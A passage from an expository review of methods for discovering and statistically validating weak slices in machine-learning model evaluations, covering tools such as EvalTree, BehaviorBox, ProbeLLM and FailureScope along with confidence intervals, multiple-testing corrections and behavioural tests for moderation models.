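Zeng and colleagues used 4,000 MATH problems to build profiles of models' weaknesses and another 1,000 to check them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, solved 48.7% of the 1,000. It did worse on the skills in its profile, solving 16.7% of the problems on polynomial equations with complex roots, 25.0% on recursive sequences and 35.1% on spatial reasoning. The profile also included numeral systems, where its accuracy was 46.5%, only slightly below its overall accuracy. The paper doesn't give the number of problems for each skill, so 16.7% could be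 one right answer out of six.

EvalTree was compared with two other methods. TextDiff shows a language model 50 items that the tested model got wrong and 50 that it got right, and asks for likely weaknesses. QualEval sorts all the items into a single list of 20 skills. Two of the ten weaknesses TextDiff proposed for Llama were not weaknesses, since the model scored 50.0% on one and 60.0% on the other. Across weakness profiles of different sizes, accuracy on new items was lowest for the skills EvalTree picked.

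GPT-4o mini both wrote the original skill labels and matched new problems to skills, so a mistake about what a problem requires could affect both the profile and the check. Another check instead used embeddings to place new items in the tree, although the embeddings still came from skill labels. On four benchmarks, accuracy on new items in the weak branches was generally below the chosen threshold, and it generally fell further with a lower threshold.

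To measure how many weaknesses a method misses, the team planted some, as SpotCheck does. They wrote a list of ten and simulated a model that had them. The simulated model had a 70% chance of solving an ordinary problem. Each listed weakness that applied to a problem multiplied this chance by 0.2, so one weakness reduced it to 14% and two reduced it to 2.8%. With ten weaknesses in each profile, the results were:

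| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

TextDiff and QualEval found nearly all the affected problems because their descriptions were broad. One planted weakness concerned Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. EvalTree named the formulas, while QualEval's closest description covered linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general. But the researchers designed the simulated model to fail at particular skills, so the test can't show that real models' failures are also grouped by skill.

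A training experiment gives better evidence that the profiles are useful. Llama's accuracy on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4% after training on 128 new problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found. This gain was about 2.5 times that from training on the same number of general maths problems.

A profile can also reveal a problem with how failure is defined. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses and vote for the better one, EvalTree found a branch about ethical and sensitive communication where GPT-4 ranked well below some much weaker models. An automatic moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the requests in this branch as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the whole site. When one response was toxic and the other was not, voters in this branch chose the toxic one 86.8% of the time. GPT-4 often lost because it refused toxic requests, so anyone relying on the ranking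 alone would have counted those refusals as a weakness.

### Comparing two models word by word

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models without judging any responses. It gives both models the same existing text and compares the probability each assigns to every word, given the words before it. A slice is a group of words in similar contexts, such as "were" in "if you were", that one model predicts better than the other.

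BehaviorBox represents each word by the two models' probabilities and a 768-number embedding that reflects the word and its context. The probabilities would have little influence beside 768 other numbers, so BehaviorBox scales them up until they make up 70% of the total magnitude. Domino gives extra weight to labels and predictions for the same reason.

BehaviorBox then looks for patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few building blocks called features. The autoencoder used about 50 of its 3,000 features for each word. For each feature, BehaviorBox collects up to 50 words that express it most strongly. It keeps the feature if the typical gap between the models' probabilities is more than 0.1, or if one probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other. A language model describes what the words have in common, and the researchers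 correct or discard bad descriptions.

They ran it on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text, using Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models from 2023 and 2024. The usual aggregate metric is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 13.9, much worse than the 9.9 for the version without chat training. Yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, including some common phrases and grammatical constructions. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B had almost the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), but comparisons between these two families produced more features than any other comparison. For instance, Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo was better at predicting semicolons and commas.

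BehaviorBox measures these gaps on the same words it used to find the features, so it probably overstates them. Tjuatja and Neubig ran a more independent check on text generated freely by the 13B versions of the two models. They predicted which model would produce each of eight strings more often, and six predictions held at the usual significance level. Only three would still be significant after a standard correction for eight tests. A seventh prediction, about "morrow" as in "to-morrow", could not be tested in the original sample because the string never appeared. In 5,000 texts from each model, Llama used it 20 times and OLMo never did.

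BehaviorBox can find real differences between models that perplexity doesn't show, but some of them, such as how the models handle commas, matter to few people choosing a model. A model can also assign a low probability to an author's exact wording and still write something just as good. BehaviorBox is therefore more useful for suggesting hypotheses about how two models differ than for deciding whether either is good enough.

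### Searching for new failing questions

EvalTree and BehaviorBox can only find weaknesses that existing data happens to cover. The ProbeLLM tool, which appeared in February 2026, writes new questions and uses the tested model's answers to decide where to look next. It starts from benchmark questions that the model got wrong and runs two kinds of search:

- The broad search groups the questions tried so far, shows a language model one example from each group and asks for a question on a different topic.
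- The local search makes small changes to one question, such as replacing a name or a quantity, to see whether the failure recurs.

Each new question becomes a branch of the question that led to it. To choose which branch to extend, ProbeLLM uses a rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

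*N*(*v*) is the number of questions ProbeLLM has tried from branch *v*, *E*(*v*) is how many of them the model got wrong, and *u* is the branch above *v*. The first term favours branches where the model fails often, and the second favours branches with few attempts. Suppose β is 1 and *u* has 12 attempts. A branch with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 1.10, and a branch with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 1.61. ProbeLLM extends the second branch, because two attempts are too few to estimate its failure rate reliably.

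A generated question may be ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer, which would make a correct response look like a failure. ProbeLLM therefore writes only questions with a definite answer. The language model that writes them can run code to check calculations and search the web to check facts. If its code still fails after three retries, ProbeLLM discards the question. In the main tests, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, wrote the questions and compared the tested model's responses with the reference answers. In a human check, reviewers found 93.6% of the reference answers correct and agreed with all of GPT-5.2's comparisons.

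An error rate of 6.4% in the reference answers is small, but it matters more for strong models. Suppose this rate applies to all the questions, and the tested model answers the affected ones correctly. ProbeLLM would count those correct answers as failures. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, failed 75% of its questions, so false failures would make up about 9% of its recorded failures. GPT-5.2 failed only 29%, so they would make up about 22%. Someone investigating a strong model should check its failures by hand before looking for a pattern in them.

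ProbeLLM groups failures by embedding each question together with a language model's description of the error. Two wrong answers about chemistry can therefore fall into different groups if one comes from bad arithmetic and the other from a factual error. A language model then names each group based on its most typical failures and some from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with a similar question that the tested model got right, and these pairs should keep the name from being too broad.

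*ProbeLLM* reports 11 groups of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, compared with 2 from the model's failures on existing benchmarks. But 32% to 50% of failures fitted no group in the five models for which the paper reports this share. These may be isolated mistakes, or failure modes with too few examples to form a group.

Human reviewers found the descriptions faithful and useful, but their judgments don't show how often a model fails on new questions that match them. The groups contain only failures, as CB-SLICE's do. The overall failure rates don't help either, because the search favours questions the model is likely to get wrong. An evaluator would need to write new questions from each description and count both right and wrong answers.

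### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

EvalTree groups items by meaning, and even ProbeLLM relies on descriptions of the question and the error. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models pass and which fail them. For example, an algebra problem and a programming task belong together if models A and D solve both while B and C fail both, even if the tasks share no words or subject. Saban works at Patronus AI, an evaluation company, so he may have a commercial interest in the result.

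The study, from June 2026, used 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and results from 18 models. It kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. FailureScope represents each task by an embedding of its text and a list of 18 passes and fails, scales the two to the same length and joins them:

$$z = \big[\, 0.1\, \hat{z}_{\text{meaning}} \;\|\; 0.9\, \hat{z}_{\text{behaviour}} \,\big]$$

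Because squared distance uses the squares of these weights, behaviour counts 81 times as much as meaning. The small contribution from meaning helps separate tasks that every model fails, which would otherwise look identical. FailureScope then finds 25 groups, and a language model names each one from five examples.

Saban tested whether these groups could reduce the number of tasks needed to find a new model's weaknesses. The test left out one model at a time, formed groups from the other 17, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the groups by how badly the omitted model did on them. It then compared this ranking with the one from all the tasks, using Kendall's τ:

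$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This τ is a rank correlation, not EvalTree's threshold. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.81 means that about 90% of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0.34 means about 67%.

| How the tasks were chosen | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
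|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread across the six benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Most uncertain outcomes | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Spread across FailureScope's groups | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

FailureScope did best with 50 tasks, but its lead over the better alternatives had disappeared by 100. The test also favours FailureScope, because the goal is to recover a ranking of FailureScope's own groups and its sample is spread across those groups.

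The sample of 50 is also hard to reconcile with the method. FailureScope is supposed to take at least three tasks from every group, which would require at least 75 tasks for 25 groups. There may have been fewer groups when the omitted model was left out, but the paper doesn't give their number. If there were 25, a sample of 50 would average two tasks per group, and a group with two tasks can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%.

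A more serious problem is that many of the underlying results may be scoring errors. Saban counts 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures. Of these, 453 come from MBPP, which has 500 simple programming tasks in the sample, but only 4 come from HumanEval, a similar benchmark with 164 tasks. Another 356 come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a group about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks, while Llama 3 70B, a much older model, failed 7%. A scoring fault is more likely than a real weakness in the newer model. If the universal failures from MBPP and MMLU are mostly scoring errors, they affect about 65% of the tasks that FailureScope grouped.

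### Do the two groupings match?

Only Saban, of these researchers, compares the two kinds of grouping on the same tasks. Grouping by meaning alone produced groups of which 40% contained tasks from more than one benchmark, and left about 45% of tasks in no group. Grouping by behaviour alone produced groups of which 81.2% contained tasks from more than one benchmark, and left 20.3% of tasks in no group. The two methods therefore organise the tasks differently, though the comparison doesn't measure how often they put the same pair of tasks together.

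The group names suggest that tasks failed by the same models sometimes share a recognisable skill but often don't. In an earlier version with 15 groups, a second language model checked whether sampled tasks fitted their group's name, and judged that 54.7% did. The figure was 93.3% for arithmetic groups but 30.0% for the parts of one very large group.

Some of this mismatch may come from the data. If a scoring fault makes the newer models fail both a history question and a programming task, FailureScope will tend to group them together. Also, 55.2% of the pass-or-fail results were missing, because 12 of the 18 models had no results for three of the benchmarks. FailureScope filled each gap with that model's average, so 12 of the 18 entries for each task in those benchmarks contain no information about the task.

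A separate study of 363 tasks built from conversations shows more clearly what grouping by behaviour can add. The largest group had 162 tasks that all five tested models failed. These tasks involved many different skills, but most came from the longest conversations. Grouping by skill would have separated them and hidden this pattern. An evaluator who had recorded the length of each conversation could have found it with a programmatic slice, but only if they had thought to check length.

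EvalTree provides evidence to the contrary. It grouped items by meaning alone, and the groups still predicted lower accuracy on new items. Grouping by meaning must therefore match grouping by behaviour to some extent, at least in mathematics. A better test would use tasks with reliable scoring, form groups by each method from half of them, and compare how well the groups predict failures on the other half for a model that wasn't used to form them.

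### Which is more useful before deployment?

An insurer deciding whether to use a model to draft letters about claims needs to know how often the model fails on the kinds of letter it sends. If a weakness is described in words, such as "explaining exclusions in a policy", staff can pick out the letters that involve this skill and test the model on them. A group based on which models pass and fail is harder to apply, because a new letter has no such record until someone has run the other models on it and judged their responses.

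Meaning is therefore the better basis for this decision, as long as the insurer measures accuracy on its own letters. Even a correct ranking of the model's weaknesses is not enough, because it doesn't show which skills, if any, are good enough to use.

Knowing how similar models behave is useful for choosing which tests to run, because they may fail in similar places. Saban used the most similar other model to predict whether an omitted model would fail more than half the tasks in each group. This gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote among the models, though shared scoring faults could explain some of that success. In mathematics, *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that small and large models in the same family, including Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, made similar kinds of error in similar proportions. An insurer moving to a larger model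 from the same family could start by retesting the old model's weaknesses. But the larger model may make each kind of error much less often, so the old failure rates would be poor estimates of the new ones.

Patterns of failure can also show that a skill has been described too broadly. If a model drafts 70% of the letters about exclusions correctly, it may have a 30% chance of failing on any of them, or it may always fail on one kind. Running several models on the same letters could help distinguish these cases. If most of the models fail on the same letters, the insurer should read those letters together and look for a narrower description of the skill. It should also check the marking, since a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern.

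## Checking that a failing slice is real

An insurer that finds a group of letters with many model failures still has to check whether the model also fails on other letters of that kind. Johnson and colleagues tested how often people identify a real weakness by looking at such groups.

### A test with 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small and now old image model, to recognise objects in the COCO photographs. They chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random samples of the model's errors. (Domino and PlaneSpot both cluster photographs by their embeddings and by how the model did on them.)

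Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of these 60 groups, without knowing where the groups came from. They saw 20 photographs at a time, with red borders around the errors. For each group, they described one kind of photograph they thought the model did worse on, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the photographs that matched. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 failure hypotheses.

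To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the closest 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, without knowing the model's error rate on them. They wrote down rules for doubtful cases. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photograph had to show a person, and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth.

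At least 15 matching photographs were found for 136 of the hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on its matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the same object.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |
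| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors (*p* = 0.0007, where *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if none existed). For PlaneSpot, *p* was 0.38. Domino also beat random errors at every other threshold from 10 to 40 points. The true *p* values are probably somewhat higher, because the tests treated the hypotheses as independent even though each student wrote 12 of them and three students described each group.

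Coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was only 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. The students also disagreed often, with all three writing equivalent descriptions for only 25% of these slices and three different ones for 30%.

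The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers found matching photographs. CLIP favours clear, typical views. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. If it was right on 60% of the photographs matching some description, the hypothesis that it does worse on them would be correct against the 88% baseline and wrong against the 58% one. When Johnson and colleagues used all photographs of the object as the baseline, the share of correct hypotheses fell from 51% to 37%. When they also changed the search to favour photographs closer to the description than to the object's name, it rose to 68%. Domino came first and random errors last each time, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

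The matching photographs came from the same test set as the slices, so the students may have already seen some of them, which would make hypotheses look correct more often. The study also covers only students, everyday photographs and one model, so radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Suppose a model recognises giraffes in 90% of all photographs, and also in 90% of the 400 that include zebras. Those 400 photographs contain 40 errors. An algorithm that looks for errors might return 20 similar photographs from this group, 14 of them errors. The user sees zebras in every photograph and an accuracy of 30%, and wrongly concludes that zebras confuse the model. The accuracy is low because the algorithm picked 35% of the group's errors and less than 2% of its correct answers.

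A significance test on those 20 photographs would be even more misleading. In a random sample of 20 from a group with 90% accuracy, the chance of 14 or more errors is about one in five billion. That would look like overwhelming evidence of a failing slice, but it would only show that the sample wasn't random.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection is why coherence did not predict correctness.

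### Testing the whole group

The main remedy is to put the hypothesis into words, then gather examples that match it whether or not the model got them right. In the zebra example, this would mean measuring accuracy on all 400 photographs or a random sample. SemSlicer gathers slices this way, although its labelling errors can distort the measured gap. Taking only the closest matches to the description is riskier, as the broccoli figures show.

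The examples used for the check should also be new, because an evaluator who picks the largest of many gaps will tend to pick one that chance has enlarged. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, 160 questions about linked tables. They looked for patterns in half of the questions and checked them on the other half. In the first half, the error rate was 67 percentage points higher on questions that needed three lookups than on questions that needed one. In the second half, the gap was 48 points. Of the six patterns they confirmed, the three with the largest gaps in the first half all had smaller gaps in the second.

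Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who present *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, warn against looking at the results before choosing which groups to test. An evaluator who revises a hypothesis after checking it on new data therefore needs more new data to check the revision.

The two sets must not share near-copies either. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a language model before and after a change, such as further training. It splits the data by prompt, so that all responses to a prompt stay in the same part. One language model uses the first part to propose a difference between the two versions. Another scores how well each response in the second part fits that difference, with no label showing which version wrote it. In a medical dataset, the equivalent precaution would be to keep all of a patient's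 X-rays in the same set.

Johnson and colleagues also recommend looking for counter-examples. Most tools help users find more examples like the ones that suggested the hypothesis, which can strengthen a false belief. Someone who suspects that the model fails when zebras are present could look for photographs with zebras that it got right. A few of these would not refute the hypothesis, because a model with 60% accuracy on a group still gets most of it right, but finding that the model got 360 of 400 such photographs right would. Checking errors just outside the group can also show that its description is too narrow, for example if the model misses giraffes among cattle as often as among zebras.

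### How much a small slice can show

Even a properly gathered slice may be too small to settle the question. Suppose a model is right on 40 of 50 examples. Its accuracy on the slice is 80%, but its accuracy on all inputs of this kind could be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, calculated by a method that should capture the true value 95% of the time. For a proportion, one good choice is the Wilson interval. If *p̂* is the observed accuracy, *n* the number of examples and *z* is 1.96, it is:

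$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

If a model gets 40 out of 50 examples in a slice right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that slice runs from about 67% to 89%. If its overall accuracy is 85%, it could be doing much worse than average on the slice or slightly better. With 160 right out of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many examples.

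The more familiar method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which works badly for small samples. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both methods on simulated results with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which start from a range of possible accuracies and update it with the data.

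The Wilson formula assumes that the examples are independent. Fifty comments from five discussions provide less information than fifty from different discussions, because comments in the same discussion tend to be similarly difficult. For grouped data like this, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

Some slices are too small to show whether a failure is real. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for a test to detect unequal treatment. It compares a group's rejection rate with the overall rate, but similar calculations apply to error rates. If the overall rejection rate is 30%, at least six members of a group of ten must be rejected for the difference to be significant. If the overall rate is 90%, the difference can't be significant unless the group has at least 35 members,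 even if all of them are rejected.

### Testing many slices

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 slices and reports any that does significantly worse than average at the 5% level. If the model is really as accurate on each slice as it is overall, this will produce up to about 10 false alarms on average. The number can be lower because errors come in whole numbers. For example, if each slice has 50 examples and overall accuracy is 90%, a slice needs at least ten errors to be significant, and about five of the 200 will have that many by chance.

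The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 slices, each must pass at the 0.025% level instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it makes real failures much easier to miss. Suppose the model's true accuracy on one of the slices is 75%:

| Test | Errors needed out of 50 | Chance of detecting the slice |
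|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 84% |
| Bonferroni for 200 slices | 15 | 25% |
| Bonferroni for 5 slices, on new data | 11 | 74% |

The last row shows the benefit of testing in two stages. The evaluator uses one dataset to choose the five most suspicious slices, then collects 50 new examples of each, so the correction has to cover only five tests. This requires extra data, and a real failure that isn't in one of the five chosen slices is not tested in the second stage.

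In their evaluation of SemSlicer, Yang and colleagues tested 26 slices at the 5% level and did not report a correction for multiple tests. Two of the seven weaknesses in the original labels, on comments about gay people and about Muslims in CivilComments, were significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Neither would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 26 tests. The slice about gay people had only about 30 comments, so its gap could be a real weakness or a chance result.

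The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of reported failures that are false. The evaluator sorts the *m* tests by *p*, starting with the smallest, and finds the largest *k* for which:

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

The evaluator then reports the first *k* slices. If *m* is 200 and the target *q* is 10%, a slice reported on its own needs a *p* of at most 0.0005, but ten slices can be reported together if the tenth has a *p* of at most 0.005. The procedure suits an evaluator who can accept a few false positives in a long list. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) favoured alpha-investing, which tests slices in order and adds to its allowance for false positives after each discovery. This helps when the slices most likely to be real failures are tested first.

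Repantis and colleagues tried to estimate the number of false alarms directly, using a method called JANUS. It starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It then makes "decoys" by shuffling the yes and no labels among the questions, which removes any link with errors. If 2 of 100 decoys have a gap above some threshold, about 0.82 of 41 real properties should exceed it by chance. If six real properties exceed it, the estimated share of false alarms is 0.82 out of 6, or about 14%. JANUS uses half of the data to choose a threshold that brings this estimate down to 10% or less, then checks the surviving properties on the other half.

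The decoys brought no clear advantage. On the questions about tables, JANUS and Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six patterns. In simulations with no real patterns, JANUS reported at least one false pattern more often than Benjamini–Hochberg did (8.5% of the time against 1.4% in the worst case, after the check on the second half).

Neither method confirmed any pattern on two public benchmarks, but Repantis and colleagues had only 150 questions from MuSiQue and 115 from LongBench v2. In simulations with the same numbers of questions, JANUS detected a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached an 80% detection rate only when the gap was about 36 points for MuSiQue and 46 for LongBench v2. Finding nothing in tests this small is therefore poor evidence that the model has no weak slices.

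### When a language model proposes the hypotheses

False alarms are an even greater problem when a language model searches for patterns in another model's behaviour, because the searching model can turn a few striking examples into a general claim. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported by existing methods were false.

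They then spent half of each method's queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them with new queries. To decide which patterns to report, they used e-values. An e-value is like the money held by someone who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that there is no pattern. If that claim is true, the gambler should have no more than $1 on average, so a large sum is evidence of a pattern. One way to calculate an e-value from *p* is:

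$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

The evaluator fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, a *p* of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. The evaluator multiplies the e-values from successive batches of queries, so three such batches give 125. A batch with no evidence (*p* = 1) halves the product.

A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, called eBH, is then used to choose which patterns to report. With 20 hypotheses and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, one pattern alone needs an e-value of at least 200, while five together need at least 40 each. Unlike the ordinary procedure, eBH keeps its guarantee however the hypotheses are related, which is useful because slices often overlap. Using eBH brought the false discovery rate down to around 10%, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries.

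Part of this loss arises because the evaluator must set a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. Someone who allows for 100 but tests only 20 needs five times as much evidence for each as someone who allows for only 20. DISCO, the new method from Madras and colleagues, corrects for the number it actually tested. To keep the guarantee valid, it stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong enough or after a fixed number of rounds, and it uses only a rough indication of the evidence so far to choose what to test next. In their experiments, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

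### Small and overlapping groups

Dividing data by several characteristics at once soon produces tiny groups, such as women over 70 whose X-rays came from a portable scanner. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score for such groups that counts only the part of a performance gap that sampling error can't explain. If the gap is 20 points and its 95% interval runs from 5 to 35, the score is 5. If the interval runs from −3 to 43, the score is 0. A score of 0 does not rule out a real disparity, which the paper acknowledges can go undetected in a small group. Reporting each interval alongside the score would let readers distinguish a group that does well from one with too little data.

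An evaluator can also use results from related groups. *SureMap* (2024) estimates accuracy on many groups together, so the estimate for older women also draws on results for women and for older people. Its estimates were at least competitive with those of earlier methods, and sometimes much better for groups defined by several characteristics. But such methods tend to pull unusual results towards the rest, which can make a failure look smaller when it occurs only in the group that combines two characteristics.

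Another way to improve estimates is to combine a few human labels with many cheap ones. Suppose an LLM judge has marked all 1,000 responses in a slice, and people have marked a random 50 of them. The judge accepts 80% of the 1,000 responses and 84% of the 50, while people accept 78% of the 50. The random 50 seem to be slightly easier than the rest, by 4 points on the judge's marks, so the corrected estimate is 78% − 4 = 74%. In general, the estimate is:

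$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar{s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{s}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

*Ȳ* is the average human mark, *s̄* is the judge's average mark, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge (1 in the example). This method is called prediction-powered inference. A judge that is consistently too generous doesn't bias the estimate, because the excess appears in both of the judge's averages and cancels out. With the best choice of λ and a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's marks and people's, the interval is 40% narrower than with the human labels alone. Matching that without the judge would take almost three times as many human labels.

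Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, extend the method to many related groups. They use human labels from the other groups to learn how the judge's marks correspond to people's, then correct the result with labels from the group in question. In a study of how language models answered election questions for different kinds of user, this gave narrower intervals when human labels were scarce. They also prove that learning from the other groups helps in large samples only if the relationship between the judge's marks and people's is nonlinear. The intervals rely on the same large-sample approximation that Bowyer and colleagues criticise, so they may be too narrow for a slice with few human labels.

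### Real gaps with other explanations

A gap that passes all these checks may still come from the choice of metric. Suppose a classifier performs the same in every group, detecting 90% of cancers and correctly clearing 70% of healthy patients. Its F1 is 0.58 in a group where 20% have cancer, but 0.06 in a group where 1% do, because false alarms there far outnumber the cancers it finds. In a test on images of skin lesions, Sutariya and Petersen found significant differences between groups in accuracy but none in AUC, which doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

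They also tested a chest X-ray model that predicts whether a patient has no disease. It wrongly labelled sick patients as disease-free significantly more often in some racial groups than in others, although the AUCs did not differ significantly. The model may therefore have ranked patients about equally well within each group, while using the same cut-off for every group produced different error rates. The extra missed diagnoses would still harm patients, but changing the cut-off might prevent more of them than retraining the model.

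Some inputs are also harder than others for any model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally do better on some groups than on others if their data differ. If one hospital's X-rays are blurrier, a model may do worse on its patients even if it handles blur as well as can be expected. The paper suggests weighting the examples so that the groups are alike in features such as blur, then comparing the model's performance on them again. This works only for differences that someone has measured, so a hospital with no record of image quality would first have to rate its X-rays.

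## Testing a model against what a community or organisation expects

A model can treat two groups of inputs very differently without failing. For example, a forum wants its moderation model to flag insults more often than jokes. Whether such a difference counts as a failure depends on what the people using the model expect of it. MIT Kaleidoscope, the 2023 tool that builds slices from a few seed examples, lets users turn their expectations into tests.

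### Types of test

Suresh and colleagues distinguish three types of behaviour. In an output test, the user specifies the answer that the model should give on a slice *A*. The score is the share of examples that get this answer:

$$\text{score}(A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{model}(x) = \hat{y}\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the model gives the desired answer *ŷ* and 0 if it doesn't. If a forum bans xenophobic attacks and the model flags 60 of the 80 such attacks in a slice, the score is 75%.

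The other two types also appear in CheckList, the template tool: invariance tests, where a difference should not affect the model, and directional tests, where it should move the output a certain way. Both use *f*(*x*), the model's estimate of the probability that comment *x* breaks the rules. The user can compare two slices, *A* and *B*, or compare each comment in one slice before and after an edit *t*:

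$$\Delta_{\text{slices}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} f(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} f(x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{edit}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\big(f(t(x)) - f(x)\big)$$

An invariance test passes if the difference is close enough to zero. A directional test passes if the difference is large enough and in the expected direction. A statistical test can set the threshold.

| Test | Comparison | Example of an expectation |
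|---|---|---|
| Output | None | The model should flag xenophobic attacks |
| Invariance | Two slices | It should be about as likely to flag anti-Asian comments as anti-Semitic ones |
| Invariance | Before and after an edit | Adding "lol" to a xenophobic attack should make no difference |
| Directional | Two slices | It should be more likely to flag xenophobic attacks than civil discussion |
| Directional | Before and after an edit | Replacing "you" with "you prick" in a civil comment should raise the probability |

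CheckList scores each example separately, whereas MIT Kaleidoscope averages the changes. Averaging can hide some failures. If an edit raises the probability by 30 points for half the comments and lowers it by 30 points for the rest, the average change is zero, and the user would see the problem only in Kaleidoscope's chart of individual changes.

### What each comparison can show about causes

An edit leaves the rest of the comment alone, so any change in the model's output is caused by the edit. But an edited comment may be unlike anything people write. Replacing "Jewish" with "Asian" in an anti-Semitic comment, for instance, is unlikely to produce a typical anti-Asian comment.

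A comparison of two slices uses real comments, so it gives a better idea of how the model will behave on the forum. It is less useful for finding the cause of a gap in performance, because the slices may differ in several ways. Suppose the model flags anti-Semitic comments more often than anti-Asian ones, and the anti-Semitic comments are also much shorter. Either the content or the length could explain the gap. The gap will affect the forum's members either way, so a forum deciding whether to adopt the model may not need to know the cause. A developer who wants to fix the model does, and could start by comparing comments of similar length.

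### When "no significant difference" means little

If an invariance test passes whenever the difference between two slices is not statistically significant, small slices make it easy to pass. Suppose a model flags 45% of one kind of comment and 55% of another. With 122 comments in each slice, a standard significance test would miss this difference about two times in three, and with 20 in each, about nine times in ten.

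*KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, found a gap of 0.113 between age groups on its fairness measure, which was not significant for any of 16 diseases. But the audit could reliably detect only age gaps of 0.329 or more, so the result did not show that the models treated age groups equally.

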